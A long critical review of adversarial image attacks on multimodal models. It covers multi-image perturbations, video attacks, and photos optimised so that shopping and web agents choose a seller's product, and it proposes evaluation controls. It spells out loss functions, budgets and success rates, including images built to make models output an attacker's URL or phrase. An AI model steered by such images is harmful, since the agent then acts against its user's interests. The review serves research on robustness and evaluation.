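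| Contagion loss added | 71.9% | 50.5% | 80.9% | 68.6% | 75.6% |
| Index loss added (full LAMP) | 73.4% | 52.7% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 77.7% |
| Random guessing | 77.0% | 51.1% | 61.9% | 59.8% | 72.7% |

CPGC-UAP's success rates are only 3 to 7 points above the model's error rate without an attack. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Mantis-CLIP is wrong 39.6% of the time without an attack, 51.5% under the best earlier attacks and 71.9% under LAMP. LAMP adds about 32 points and the earlier attacks about 12. Measured this way, LAMP's lead is proportionally larger than in the raw rates, but it causes less than half of the errors counted as its successes. The two papers may have used slightly different prompts, so these differences could be off by a few points.

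On NLVR2, the 52.7% is close to what guessing would produce. At least 44% of the previously correct answers must have become wrong. But the result looks like lost information, which one would expect from a fixed pattern, rather than the near-complete reversal that Zheng and colleagues achieved with perturbations computed for each item.

The BLINK result is harder to explain because Mantis-CLIP is wrong 84.5% of the time under attack, far more often than if it guessed. LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat also do much worse than guessing on NLVR2, where they are wrong on about 67% of items. This may be because the attacked models often give replies that match none of the options and are counted as wrong. Some of LAMP's success would then come from invalid replies rather than misjudged comparisons. Checking the replies would show whether this happened.

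The models' own errors also distort the comparison between targets. These are averages over the same five benchmarks:

| Target model | Wrong without an attack | Wrong under LAMP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis-CLIP (the surrogate) | 39.6% | 71.9% | 32.3 points |
| Mantis-SigLIP | 37.3% | 71.9% | 34.6 points |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 35.5% | 72.4% | 36.9 points |
| VILA-1.5 | 47.6% | 76.2% | 28.6 points |
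| LLaVA-v1.6 | 52.1% | 78.9% | 26.8 points |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 56.6% | 79.9% | 23.3 points |

Going by success rate alone, the attack works best on Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that Ishmam and colleagues didn't use to compute it. In fact, it adds the fewest errors there, and the high rate comes from a model that was already wrong more than half the time. (Jiang and colleagues merged the images into one wide picture for Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-v1.6, so the clean figures for those two are less certain.)

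It is still odd that the attack does more damage to Mantis-SigLIP and Mantis-Idefics2 than to the surrogate. Transfer usually weakens an attack a lot, and Mantis-Idefics2 has a different image encoder and language model than the surrogate and uses 64 tokens per image instead of 576. A partial explanation is that if an attack lowers every model to about the same accuracy, the most accurate model loses the most.

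All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, except one that Ishmam and colleagues call Qwen-2.5, and none is closed, so the results don't show whether LAMP would work on a current commercial model.

### Does the damage spread to the untouched images?

Ishmam and colleagues call their loss contagious because they expect the altered images to corrupt the clean ones. Every question in NLVR2 and Q-Bench has exactly two images, so if they used both patterns, there was no clean image to corrupt, even though their own description of the problem requires at least one. The contagion loss still adds about 6 points on each benchmark. If both images were altered, the only clean tokens were those of the text, so the gain must come from making the text attend more to the altered images.

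MVBench is the clearest test of a partial attack because most of the frames stay clean. The first three losses raise the error rate from 51.7% to 70.7%, and the contagion loss adds about 5 points more. Most of the increase in errors therefore doesn't depend on training the patterns to spread.

The order in which Ishmam and colleagues add the losses affects how much each one seems to contribute. They also removed one loss at a time from the version without the index loss. Removing the wrong-token loss lowers success on Mantis-Eval from 71.9% to 67.1%, although adding it first produces slightly more than half of the full attack's effect. The losses overlap a lot, and LAMP can do much of its damage without using the correct answers. On NLVR2 and BLINK, removing the contagion loss lowers success the most, by about 6 points on each, while removing any of the other three lowers it by 2 to 3 points.

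The size of the contagion effect on Mantis-Eval is also uncertain. The full attack succeeds 73.4% of the time. Without the contagion loss, the rate is 70.3% in the main results but 61.1% in an appendix. The loss therefore adds either 3 points, which is about seven of the 217 questions, or 12 points, which would make contagion an important part of the attack. The conference proceedings version includes the 70.3% figure but not the appendix.

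As further evidence, the appendix introduces a contamination index. For each pair of a clean token $i$ and an altered token $j$, it multiplies the attention from $i$ to $j$ by the distance between their internal vectors, and then averages over all pairs:

$$CI = \frac{1}{|C||N|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in N} A_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\big)$$

The index rises from 0.14 to 0.31 with the contagion loss. This is weak evidence of contagion, because the loss directly trains the attention that the index measures. Worse, if a clean token became more like the altered ones, its vector would move closer to theirs and the index would fall. A better measure would compare the clean image's tokens with the same tokens in an unattacked input. An even simpler test would be to ask a question about only a clean image. If the model can't describe that image correctly once two others are altered, the damage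 has spread.

The effect of the number of patterns is also ambiguous. On Mantis-Eval, using two patterns instead of one raises the success rate considerably, but using four or five hardly raises it further. Ishmam and colleagues take this as a sign that two patterns are enough to affect the remaining images, but Mantis-Eval questions have 2.5 images on average, so many have no third image to alter. The same test on MVBench, with one to eight altered frames, would be much more informative.

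LAMP works about as well on single-image tasks, where there are no unaltered images for it to influence. Its success rates against Mantis-CLIP are 73.5% on MM-Vet and 68.3% on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 70.3% on the multi-image benchmark Mantis-Eval in the same table. These figures are hard to interpret without the clean error rates, but they provide no evidence that the attack depends on having several images.

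### Does it matter which images the attacker controls?

Ishmam and colleagues tried altering the first image, the first two, the last two and the last. The attack succeeded most often with the first two, slightly less often with the last two, and least often with a single image at either end. The lower rates for a single image may be due to the number of altered images rather than their position. Comparing the first two with the last two isolates position, since both alter two images.

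An attack should work better when the altered images come first, because under causal attention earlier tokens never draw on later ones. In an input with eight images, patterns on the first two can change the model's internal vectors for the other six, but patterns on the last two can't. If most of the damage went through the unaltered images, moving the patterns to the end should weaken the attack a great deal. The success rate falls only a little, which suggests that most of the damage doesn't go through them.

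The likelier route is through the tokens that come after the images. A question at the end of the input can draw on every image, so an altered image can distract it from any position. (Jiang and colleagues trained Mantis with the images placed at random before or after the question. When the images come last, the question can't draw on them at all, but the answer still can.)

The small advantage of altering the first two images has other possible explanations. In the paper's formulas, the patterns are on the first two images during training, so they may work best there despite the index loss. Models can also rely more on images in some positions than in others. And if many of the test questions had only two images, the first two and the last two would be the same pictures, so a small difference would be unsurprising. The plot doesn't show which benchmark was used. Moving a single altered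 frame through all eight positions of each MVBench question would distinguish between these explanations.

The paper also includes one example in which the two images are swapped. The model is asked which of two places is more developed, and the correct answer is the second image. Under attack, the model picks the first. After the swap, it picks the second, which is again wrong. It has chosen the same photograph both times, so its answer depends on the content and not on the order, although Ishmam and colleagues present this as position sensitivity. The example fits their claim that the attack works in either order, but one example can't establish it.

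### Inconsistencies in the results

Some of the figures can't be right. On Mantis-CLIP, the UAP-VLP and Jailbreak-MLLM attacks have the same success rates on all five benchmarks, to two decimal places. Jailbreak-MLLM's rates on VILA-1.5 also match its rates on LLaVA-v1.6 on all five. One benchmark has nearly 7,000 items and another has 4,000, so these matches are very unlikely to be coincidental. Somebody probably copied a row by mistake.

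Other earlier attacks appear to improve the models' accuracy. Jailbreak-MLLM has a success rate of 20.3% against Qwen-VL-Chat on NLVR2, which would mean the model got 79.7% right under attack, but Jiang and colleagues measured only 58.7% without an attack. Ishmam and colleagues may have run the model differently or, for some rows, counted only answers that were right before the attack. In either case, the rates may not be comparable across the table. Jailbreak-MLLM's success rate against VILA-1.5 on Mantis-Eval also differs between tables, at 36.2% in one and 15.6% in another.

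A smaller concern is that none of LAMP's seven rates of wrong answers on Q-Bench could come from a single run. Q-Bench has 1,000 questions, so a single run would give a percentage with at most one decimal place, but the rate on Mantis-CLIP, for example, is 71.42%. Averaging over several runs could produce such numbers, but LAMP doesn't mention any averaging in its tables.

These problems mostly affect the earlier attacks, so the size of LAMP's lead is less certain than its effect. The evidence for that effect comes from a single paper, which Ishmam and colleagues published in March 2026. Neither an independent replication nor a successor that attacks several images seems to have appeared since.

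The closest later work, *Attention Hijacking* (2026), attacks a single image to make a model give a fixed reply, such as a refusal, whatever the question. The attack increases the influence of the image tokens on the reply and reduces that of the text, so it also works on questions it was not computed for. This makes it more plausible that attention is a useful target, but it is not evidence about whether damage spreads from one image to another.

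### Videos whose frames the model picks

Unlike an attacker who posts a few pictures on a page, one who posts a video controls every frame. But the model looks at only some of the frames, and the attacker doesn't know which. Suppose someone alters every tenth frame and the model picks eight frames without regard to which ones are altered. On average, fewer than one of the eight will be altered, and in 43% of cases none will. LAMP's MVBench result doesn't reflect this difficulty, because the altered frames are always among the eight that the model sees.

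Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, alter every frame of the video, so any frame the model samples carries a perturbation. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, cuts the video into short clips, computes a perturbation for the first frame of each clip, and copies it to the clip's other frames.

The surrogate is BLIP-2, a single-image model. PGD pushes BLIP-2's features for the frames away from their clean values, including averages over time and over the picture area. It also pushes them away from a caption that contains the correct answer. For example, the question "What is the man doing?" and the answer "eat" become the caption "The man is eating."

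Huang and colleagues also tested copying on two attacks that use Video-LLaMA as the surrogate. FMM alters only parts of selected key frames, and a stronger variant alters each key frame entirely. The table gives success rates on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos.

| Attack | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMM, key frames only | 8.7% | 18.8% | 13.8% | 27.9% (white-box) |
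| FMM, copied to all frames | 14.5% | 25.3% | 14.6% | 27.9% (white-box) |
| Whole key frames only | 11.6% | 25.3% | 15.1% | 64.1% (white-box) |
| Whole key frames, copied to all frames | 14.9% | 32.2% | 17.5% | 64.1% (white-box) |
| I2V-MLLM | 48.4% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 74.9% |

For the first three models, where these attacks have to transfer, copying raises the average success rate by only about 4 points. I2V-MLLM does far better, so the surrogate and loss seem to matter more than covering every frame. But copying can help only when the model would otherwise have sampled clean frames, and the table doesn't show how often that happened.

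Many of the questions don't require comparing frames. A single clear frame can show that a man is eating, so the model has to misread most of the sampled frames to get the answer wrong. A question about which of two events came first would be easier to spoil, because altering only the frames that show one event could be enough.

### Misleading words on a set of images

Some research on "multi-image" attacks tests models that look at only one image at a time. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) studies an attacker who writes a misleading word on each image in a set, such as "hotdog" on a picture of something else. CLIP classifies each image separately, so words written on some images can't affect how it classifies the others.

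The set matters here because someone may be checking the incoming images and would find the same word on many of them suspicious. The attacker can therefore use each word only once and has to decide which image to put it on. The researchers used 30,940 photographs that CLIP had classified correctly and 579 one-word labels, and counted any wrong classification as a success. Attacks succeeded more often when CLIP's vector for the word was already close to its vector for the image. Matching words to images by this similarity improved the success rate by 21% over random matching, and similarities computed with CLIP also helped in attacks on another model, InstructBLIP.

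The limit on repetition also matters for LAMP, because its two patterns, though invisible to a casual viewer, are the same on every image the attacker posts. Wang and colleagues point out that an inspector who knows a universal pattern can easily reverse it. To avoid this, an attacker would need many different patterns, but Ishmam and colleagues didn't test whether patterns learned separately still work when they appear together.

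## How can one image be made to win a choice among several?

A seller whose photo appears on a page of search results usually controls that photo and nothing else on the page. For a shopping agent to pick it, the altered photo has to score higher than every rival, which means higher than the best of them:

$$s(x+\delta) > \max_{j=1,\dots,n-1} s(x_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of photos on the page. A seller who can see the rivals knows what score to beat. One who can't has to think about what the rivals are likely to be. If their scores are independent of one another, and $F(s)$ is the share of photos on the site that score below $s$, then

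$$P(\text{win}) = F(s)^{\,n-1}$$

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the seller's photo scores 5, and a perturbation adds 3 points.

| Photos on the page | Chance of winning before | Chance after | Chance after, if all rivals score above 5 | Score needed to win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 6% | 41% | 13% | 8.4 |
| 8 | 1% | 21% | 3% | 9.1 |

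A selection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number and quality of the alternatives, because the same perturbation looks very effective against one random alternative and nearly useless against seven good ones.

Agents also vary their choices from one run to the next. A common model makes the chance of picking a photo proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is the photo's score, so raising the score by $\Delta$ multiplies the photo's odds by $e^{\Delta}$. Under this rule, a photo that is picked over one typical rival 70% of the time is picked 37% of the time against four such rivals and 25% against seven. Success rates measured on pairs of images will therefore usually be higher than those measured on a full page.

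### An attack computed for unknown rivals

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) describes an attack on agents that use screenshots to operate a web browser. The mock shop shows five products from the same fashion category. The attacker is a seller who knows the page layout but not which rival products will appear or where the seller's own photo will be.

The agent picks a product by clicking on it, so an attacker could try to make it output the right screen coordinates. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) takes this approach, and acknowledges that it requires more knowledge of the layout than a merchant who just uploads a picture would have. Seip and Hein avoid the problem by targeting attention. Their attack, PRAC, maximises

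$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{position, rivals}}\left[\log \frac{A(P)}{A(V)}\right]$$

with a budget of 8/255. $A(P)$ is the attention that the words of the agent's reasoning pay to the seller's photo, and $A(V)$ is their attention to the whole screenshot. (The full formula averages this over the relevant words, layers and attention heads.) The ratio rises when the agent looks more at the seller's photo or less at anything else on the page. PRAC can therefore gain by making the rivals matter less.

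At each step, PRAC averages the gradients over all five positions. It keeps the same rival images for a number of steps before replacing one of them. Chameleon, an earlier attack that changes the position and all the rival images at every step, did much worse in the same tests. Seip and Hein think these changes left it without a consistent direction to follow.

Each altered photo was tested on 25 pages per prompt, five times in every position, alongside rival products that hadn't been used to create the attack. Averaged over four open models, PRAC made the agent pick the seller's product 83.7% of the time, up from 20.7% before the attack. The rate was 61.1% when the photo was trained directly to produce the reasoning that selects it, and 35.5% when "Choose this product" was written on the photo. With prompts that had the agent click without writing any reasoning, PRAC succeeded 64% to 99%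 of the time, depending on the model.

The agents consistently favoured some products and ignored others, so they weren't choosing at random, even though 20.7% is close to one in five. PRAC therefore had to overcome differences in the products' appeal as well as their position. One of the models, Kimi-VL, tended to pick the first product on the page, and PRAC overcame that too.

On a mock accommodation site with eight listings, PRAC raised the average selection rate from 11.2% to 50.5%. In the shop, it had multiplied the odds of selection by about 20. The same multiplier would give a rate of about 71% here, so the extra listings explain only part of the drop from the shop result. The photos also took up less of the screen, and the agent could see each listing's price, rating and room type. Results ranged from 25.5% for GLM-4.6V to 89.4% for Qwen3-VL.

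PRAC needs the weights of the agent's model or of the model it was built from. Photos computed on Qwen3-VL worked almost as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, but much worse on a third, Cosmos-Reason2. Seip and Hein also computed photos on three open models at once and tested them on two small commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano. Both selected the altered photos at rates within a few points of those for unaltered photos.

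### TRAP: redrawing the picture

Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025), in *TRAP*, don't need the target's weights. Instead of adding a small pattern, their attack has an image generator redraw the attacker's picture so that it suggests a flattering phrase, such as "luxury" or "premium quality". It starts from $e_0$, the vector that a CLIP encoder computes for the picture, and looks for a new vector $e$ that minimises

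$$L = \lambda_1 L_{LPIPS} + \lambda_2\big(1 - \cos(e, e_{text})\big) + \lambda_3 \,\|d(e) - d(e_0)\|^2$$

The middle term pulls $e$ towards $e_{text}$, the vector for the phrase. The other two terms are meant to keep the picture natural. $L_{LPIPS}$ uses the LPIPS similarity metric to penalise visible differences from the starting picture. The function $d$ extracts the features that a small extra network treats as unrelated to the phrase, such as colour and fine detail, and the last term discourages changes to them. The generator, Stable Diffusion, then turns $e$ into a picture.

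Another component produces a mask of the regions where the edit should be concentrated. But the method averages the mask into a single number before using it, which removes all information about where those regions are.

Kang and colleagues describe TRAP's changes to an image as imperceptible to people, although the method doesn't limit how much a pixel can change. The attacker needs the competing images and many queries to the target model. TRAP makes up to 20 attempts, and after each one it estimates how often the model picks the new image. At 100 choices per estimate, one image could require 2,000 queries.

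The experiment used 100 captioned photos from the public COCO dataset. The researchers showed the model four pictures side by side in one image and had it pick one, repeating the choice 100 times with the pictures in random orders. An attack counted as successful if the model picked the attacker's picture more than 25% of the time.

| | LLaVA-1.5-34B | Gemma3-8B | Mistral-small-3.1-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
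| Starting picture | 21% | 17% | 14% |
| Bandit (pixel attack using queries) | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| SPSA (pixel attack using queries) | 36% | 27% | 22% |
| Stable Diffusion without optimisation | 24% | 18% | 18% |
| TRAP | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% doesn't mean that the models always picked the attacker's picture. The average picture in a set of four gets 25% of the choices, so an attack could score 100% by making every picture slightly more popular than average. The starting pictures were also deliberately poor. The researchers used a negative prompt to generate a "bad image" for each item and checked that the model picked it less often than the threshold. (None of these should then count as a success, so the figures of 14% to 21% may be average selection rates instead.)

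Repeated attempts also help the attack. A picture that the model picks 20% of the time would be picked more than 25 times out of 100 in about 9% of checks, and would do so at least once in 20 checks about 84% of the time. If Kang and colleagues used the same check to stop the search and to score the result, some successes could be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of them, because they report that the success rate stays high when they raise the threshold.

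Seip and Hein tried TRAP in their shop, starting from ordinary product photos. The agents picked the redrawn products 17.6% of the time, slightly less often than the originals, and Seip and Hein note that the pictures often looked unnatural. They used different models and showed a whole web page, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that TRAP may help bad pictures more than decent ones.

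### Steering web agents through thumbnails

*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lets the seller change an item's description as well as its thumbnail. The agent picks one item from a page of eight films or eight shop products that all fit the user's request.

The attack on the thumbnail pushes its CLIP vector towards the phrase "Best {category}", with the item's category filled in, and away from "Skip this". If $E$ is the encoder, it maximises

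$$\|E(x+\delta) - e_{\text{skip}}\|_2 - \|E(x+\delta) - e_{\text{best}}\|_2$$

with a budget of 8/255. To help the perturbation transfer, each step uses 12 encoders drawn at random from a pool of 19, and several random crops of the image.

The researchers found the two phrases by trial and error. GPT-4.1 suggested pairs, and the researchers tested them on a surrogate, the open model Qwen-2.5-VL. They numbered the items from 1 to 8, asked the surrogate to answer with a single number, and measured how much each perturbation raised the probability of the target item's number. GPT-4.1 also rewrote that item's description step by step, using the target agent's choices as feedback.

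The table shows how often each agent picked the target item, over 100 rounds per figure. Random choice would give 12.5%.

| Agent's model | Films, text only | Films, text and image | Products, text only | Products, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral-Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

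Most of the gain comes from the text, which raises the average selection rate from 12.5% to about 44%. The image adds another 3.5 points, or a tenth of the total gain. With 100 rounds per figure, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The image helps most on Qwen-2.5-VL, the model family the researchers used to choose the phrases.

The paper also tests the image alone, pushing it towards a popular search term such as "marble table". GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, and Qwen-2.5-VL's from 6.5% to 25.3%. The paper reports these as relative increases of 59% and 289%, but after the attack GPT-4.1 still picked another item about four times out of five, and Qwen-2.5-VL about three times out of four. Both models' rates before the attack were below the 12.5% expected from random choice, so random choice may not be the right baseline for the main results.

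The target was a random item in each round, so its position varied among the eight available. This keeps position from consistently favoring the target, but leaves only about a dozen rounds per position in each figure. Repeating every page in several orders would have been a stronger control.

Changing how a model describes a picture is much easier than making the model choose it. In another test by Jiang, Bai and colleagues, perturbations of the same size made GPT-4.1 describe a picture as something else, such as a dog instead of a cat, in 62.5% of cases. "Best" may be a poor target because it doesn't correspond to any particular appearance. An attacker can instead make one item resemble something that would win or lose the comparison.

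*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* perturbs a photo of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo so that public CLIP encoders represent it similarly to a photo of an overweight person. Grok 4.2 then picked Elon Musk, whose photo was unaltered, as the one in better shape, citing his "leaner physique". This single example shows that an attack computed on public encoders can change a comparison by a commercial model. The small gains from "Best" and the failure of PRAC on commercial models therefore don't mean that those models are safe from an attack with a well-chosen target.

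### Edits that people can see

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studies visible edits instead of hidden patterns. The researchers used 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, finding a house, hiring a job candidate and booking a hotel. They first had an image-editing model make each picture more appealing, with instructions to leave the main subject unchanged. They then improved the edits with three methods.

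Their own method, CVPO, starts with two edited versions of a picture. Gemini 3 Flash compares them under three different judging prompts and explains what would have made the losing version better. A language model uses this feedback to propose new edits, and the best of these becomes the next challenger. The process stops when the votes are about evenly split, or after 30 rounds.

In the evaluation, nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between versions of different items, such as the edited photo of one bag and the original photo of another. The table shows how often they picked each version when CVPO made the edits, with results for people from a similar experiment. Each rate is an average over the different images a version was compared with, so 50% is neutral.

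| | Original | After one edit | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range across the nine models | 22–33% | 53–57% | 67–73% |
| People | 29% | 59% | 66% |

A single edit roughly doubled the selection rate for most models, and optimisation added another 10 to 20 percentage points. People responded almost as strongly, though for them the gain from optimisation wasn't statistically significant. The effect on people was largest for job candidates, whose selection rate rose from 19% to 72%, and smallest for products, whose rate rose from 38% to 60%. This experiment included 64 of the study's 154 participants.

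Models and people differed more when choosing between images from the three methods. The models picked VisualTextGrad's final images only 13% to 31% of the time and CVPO's 54% to 77% of the time. People picked the two methods' images at nearly the same rate, 51% and 52%. Some of the changes CVPO finds therefore seem to appeal to models but not to people, even though both prefer its images to the originals.

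The researchers showed every pair to the models in both orders and discarded the pair if the choice changed. This is a stricter control than random placement, but it can exaggerate the effect of the edits. A model is most likely to change its choice when the two images are almost equally appealing, so discarding those pairs leaves a higher proportion of clear wins. Counting them as ties would give a more cautious estimate.

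### Where does presentation become manipulation?

A pattern that nobody can see gives the buyer no information about the product. If it changes the agent's choice, the agent has made a mistake, even if the product is good. PRAC and the thumbnail attack both limit the change to 8/255, which also rules out any real improvement in the photo. Seip and Hein say that people would either miss the change or take it for poor image quality.

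Better lighting is different because it can help a buyer see the product. It may also be weak evidence that the seller takes care. An agent that has only two photos to go on can reasonably prefer the clearer one. But the user wants the better product, so a good photo shouldn't outweigh facts about price or quality.

Some edits in *Visual Persuasion* change much more than the lighting. The optimised house photos gained pools, patios and outdoor kitchens, and lost nearby power lines. The hotel photos gained marble tables and velvet armchairs. A house with a pool may well be the better choice, so an agent that prefers it is reasoning correctly from a false picture. Such an edit would mislead a person in the same way, and the seller is at fault.

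Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance is sometimes unclear, and that some added amenities could be rational reasons to choose an image. To check that each edited picture still showed the same thing, they asked people to match it to its original. Both raters got only 11 of 400 pairs wrong, and 10 of those were pictures of people. This shows that the subjects were still recognisable, but it doesn't rule out real gains in quality, because a house remains recognisable after someone adds a pool.

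TRAP has a similar problem. Its redrawn picture might suggest a better material or a more expensive design, which would misrepresent the product. The test with Stable Diffusion alone shows that redrawing a picture isn't enough to make it win. It doesn't show whether TRAP's pictures win because they make the product look better than it is or because they exploit a weakness in the model.

Comparing models with people helps, but it can't settle whether an edit is legitimate. If people respond to an edit as strongly as models do, the edit probably isn't exploiting a flaw peculiar to the models, but both may still be choosing for a bad reason. For example, a suit and a smile made job candidates more attractive to both people and models, though these features are weak evidence of how well someone would do most jobs.

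A clearer test gives the agent criteria that determine the right answer. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the merchant wants the agent to buy a product that doesn't meet the user's criteria. Buying it is wrong, so evaluators don't have to judge whether the photo's lighting was a fair reason to prefer it.

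## What do successful attacks show about visual reasoning?

Successful attacks can be read as evidence that a model was never really comparing the images, and that its earlier correct answers came from some superficial pattern. A person who counts four dogs in one photo and two in another doesn't change her mind because some pixels became slightly lighter, but a model's answer can reverse after a change that people can hardly see.

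A successful attack on a comparison task doesn't by itself show that the model reasons badly. For example, a program could use an image classifier to count the dogs in each photo and ordinary code to check which count is larger. Even though the code compares the counts correctly, an attacker can reverse the program's answer by making the classifier count one dog where there are four.

A model can also resist an attack without reasoning well. A model that ignores the images and always answers "True" is perfectly robust. We can learn about reasoning from an attack only if we find out where the error arose.

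### Three causes of a wrong comparison

Suppose the left picture shows four dogs, the right picture shows two, and the model answers that the right one has more. It may have misperceived a picture, for example by counting only one dog on the left. It may have counted correctly but compared the counts wrongly. Or it may have mixed up the pictures and assigned the four dogs to the right one.

Models misread images and relate them wrongly even without an attack. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems that use several images, has one error category for misperceived images and another for cases where a model reads each image reasonably well but relates them wrongly. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) analyses 282 responses from OpenAI's o1 model. About a third of the errors came from faulty reasoning, and misread images were another main source.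 Few came from failing to recognise the order of the images. The proportions could be very different under attack, because an attack targets whichever weakness is easiest to exploit.

Checking only a model's final answer can miss errors in visual perception. *Do You See Me* (2025) checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's written reasoning on questions about single images and found a visual perception error in 29.0% of the responses with a correct final answer.

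### A test that separates the causes

The test starts with pairs for which the model answers the comparison correctly and also counts the dogs in each picture correctly. After the attack, it has three steps:

1. Ask the comparison question again and keep the pairs that the model now gets wrong.
2. Show each altered picture alone, ask how many dogs it contains, and work out which answer the two counts imply.
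3. If the counts imply the right answer, show both altered pictures together and ask for the count in each.

The last step is necessary because, with only two choices, a mix-up and a faulty combination produce the same wrong answer. Here is an invented result for 100 pairs, all with four dogs on the left and two on the right, for which an attack changed the answer from right to wrong.

| Counts when shown alone | Counts when shown together | Pairs | Cause |
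|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | not needed | 60 | misperceived a picture |
| 4 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 12 | misperceived a picture, but only beside the other |
| 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | lost track of which picture is which |
| 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 18 | combined correct counts wrongly |

In 72 of the 100 errors, the model misperceived the images, and it may have compared its incorrect counts correctly. Only 18 errors were in the comparison itself. These show that an attacker can disrupt that step, but not that the model couldn't compare, since it got the same pairs right before the attack.

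The 12 pairs that the model misreads only when it has both images are realistic. *MIHBench* (2025), a benchmark for errors on several images, includes an example with no attack. Given two images separately, a model correctly found no traffic lights in the first and wrongly found two in the second. When it had both images, it still found two in the second but also found one in the first.

False counts can match a model's wrong answer by coincidence. If an attack distorts the counts so much that they imply the wrong answer half the time, about half of the pairs will look like cases of misperception, even if the false counts did not affect the model's answer. Running the same test on attacked pairs that the model still gets right can control for this. If misperception causes the errors, the counts for those pairs should mostly imply the right answer.

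A second difficulty is that the attacker computed the perturbation for the comparison question, so it may lose its effect when the question changes. A correct answer to a later counting question therefore doesn't prove that the model had the correct count while comparing. This is less of a problem for perturbations that work across many questions.

Another way to isolate reasoning is to remove perception. *Lost in Perception* (2026) does this for physics and geometry problems by replacing the picture with an accurate caption. In the dog example, a tester could replace only the altered left picture with the words "a photo of four dogs". If the model then answers correctly, the altered picture caused the error, though this doesn't show whether the model misread that picture or whether the picture disrupted its reading of the other one.

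No published study appears to have run the full test on attacked comparisons, though a paper on another topic could easily include a partial version in its appendix. Ishmam and colleagues trained their patterns to draw attention away from image labels, which might make a model mix up the images, but their success rates measure only how often the model answers incorrectly.

The test would work even on BEiT3, which can only answer "True" or "False". One could give it the attacked photographs with the sentence "The left image contains four dogs", then "three dogs", and so on. If it answered "True" only for "one dog", the attack would have produced a specific wrong count. If it answered "False" for every number, the attack would only have pushed it towards "False".

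### Which controls does a benchmark need?

Sorting errors by cause is useful only if the attack caused them. At least four controls are needed to check this.

Random noise of the same size as an attack shows how many answers would change under any disturbance. The noise has to match the attack's typical change to pixel values as well as its maximum change. With a limit of 8/255, noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 levels has a typical (root-mean-square) size of about 5 levels, while PGD pushes many values to the full 8. Moving each value up or down by 8 at random is a fairer comparison for an attack that pushes values to the limit.

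Testing the images in both orders, before and after the attack, separates the attack's effect from position bias. PairBench found that some models change their judgement of two images when only the order changes. An attacked model is following content if it picks the same wrong picture in both orders, and position if it picks the left picture each time.

Perturbing an irrelevant image shows whether an attack affects the comparison or disrupts the model generally. For example, a tester can add a photo of a bicycle to a question about pictures of dogs and apply the same kind of perturbation to the bicycle photo. If just as many answers change, the attack doesn't depend on what the model sees in the dog pictures. This control matters because, in VisualFLIP, one model changed 40% of its answers after harmless edits to irrelevant parts of a picture.

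The benchmark should also count successes only on items that the model first answered correctly, because an attack doesn't cause errors that were already there. But some of those correct answers will be lucky. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 true-or-false items reliably and the other 60 at random, so that it gets 70 right, 30 of them by luck. If any change to the pixels makes it answer those 30 at random again, 15 will turn wrong, and an attack no better than random noise will have a success rate of 21%. Requiring a correct answer in both orders would lower this to about 14%, if the random answers are independent. Running the random noise on the same filtered items measures the chance successes that remain.

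### Disturbing an answer and choosing it

Even with these controls, a success rate can combine two outcomes, disturbing a model's reply and making the model produce what the attacker wanted. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured how often each occurred.

One study first optimised a picture to make several small open models output a chosen phrase, such as "visit www.example.com", whatever the user asked. It then used a second network to turn that picture into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which it added to ordinary photos and screenshots. The tests used seven phrases, seven pictures and four models, and each question included only one picture. The study compared 6,615 pairs of replies, each with one reply to the clean picture and one to the altered version. A text-matching program measured changes in wording, and a language model judged changes in meaning and checked for traces of the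 phrase.

| | All four models | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly different | 66.4% | 99.5% |
| Meaning substantially different | 46.6% | 70% |
| Any trace of the attacker's phrase | 0.756% | 1.1% |
| The phrase itself | 0.030% | 0.045% |

The attacker's phrase appeared in only two replies. In one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a screenshot of computer code as a web browser and included the attacker's web address. Liu and Lao describe a gap of about 90-fold between disturbing a reply and inserting any of the chosen content. The gap is that large when disturbance is measured by the change in wording, but it is about 62-fold when measured by the change in meaning.

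Some of the traces are doubtful. After an attack with the phrase "tell me your card number", a model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name. The model might have used those words anyway if it had badly misread the bill. Comparing its replies with those to perturbations built from the other six phrases would show whether the phrase made a difference. The main results also use only clean pictures as a baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the change in wording random noise would have caused.

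BLIP-2, a model from 2023, didn't change its reply in any of 2,205 cases. One possible explanation from Liu and Lao is that the model compresses each picture into 32 vectors, which may filter out the perturbation. A rate of exactly zero is suspicious, though, because noise of this size usually changes a word here and there. A fault in how the pictures reached the model would also produce a rate of zero. There is no sign that BLIP-2 resisted the attack by reasoning better than the newer models.

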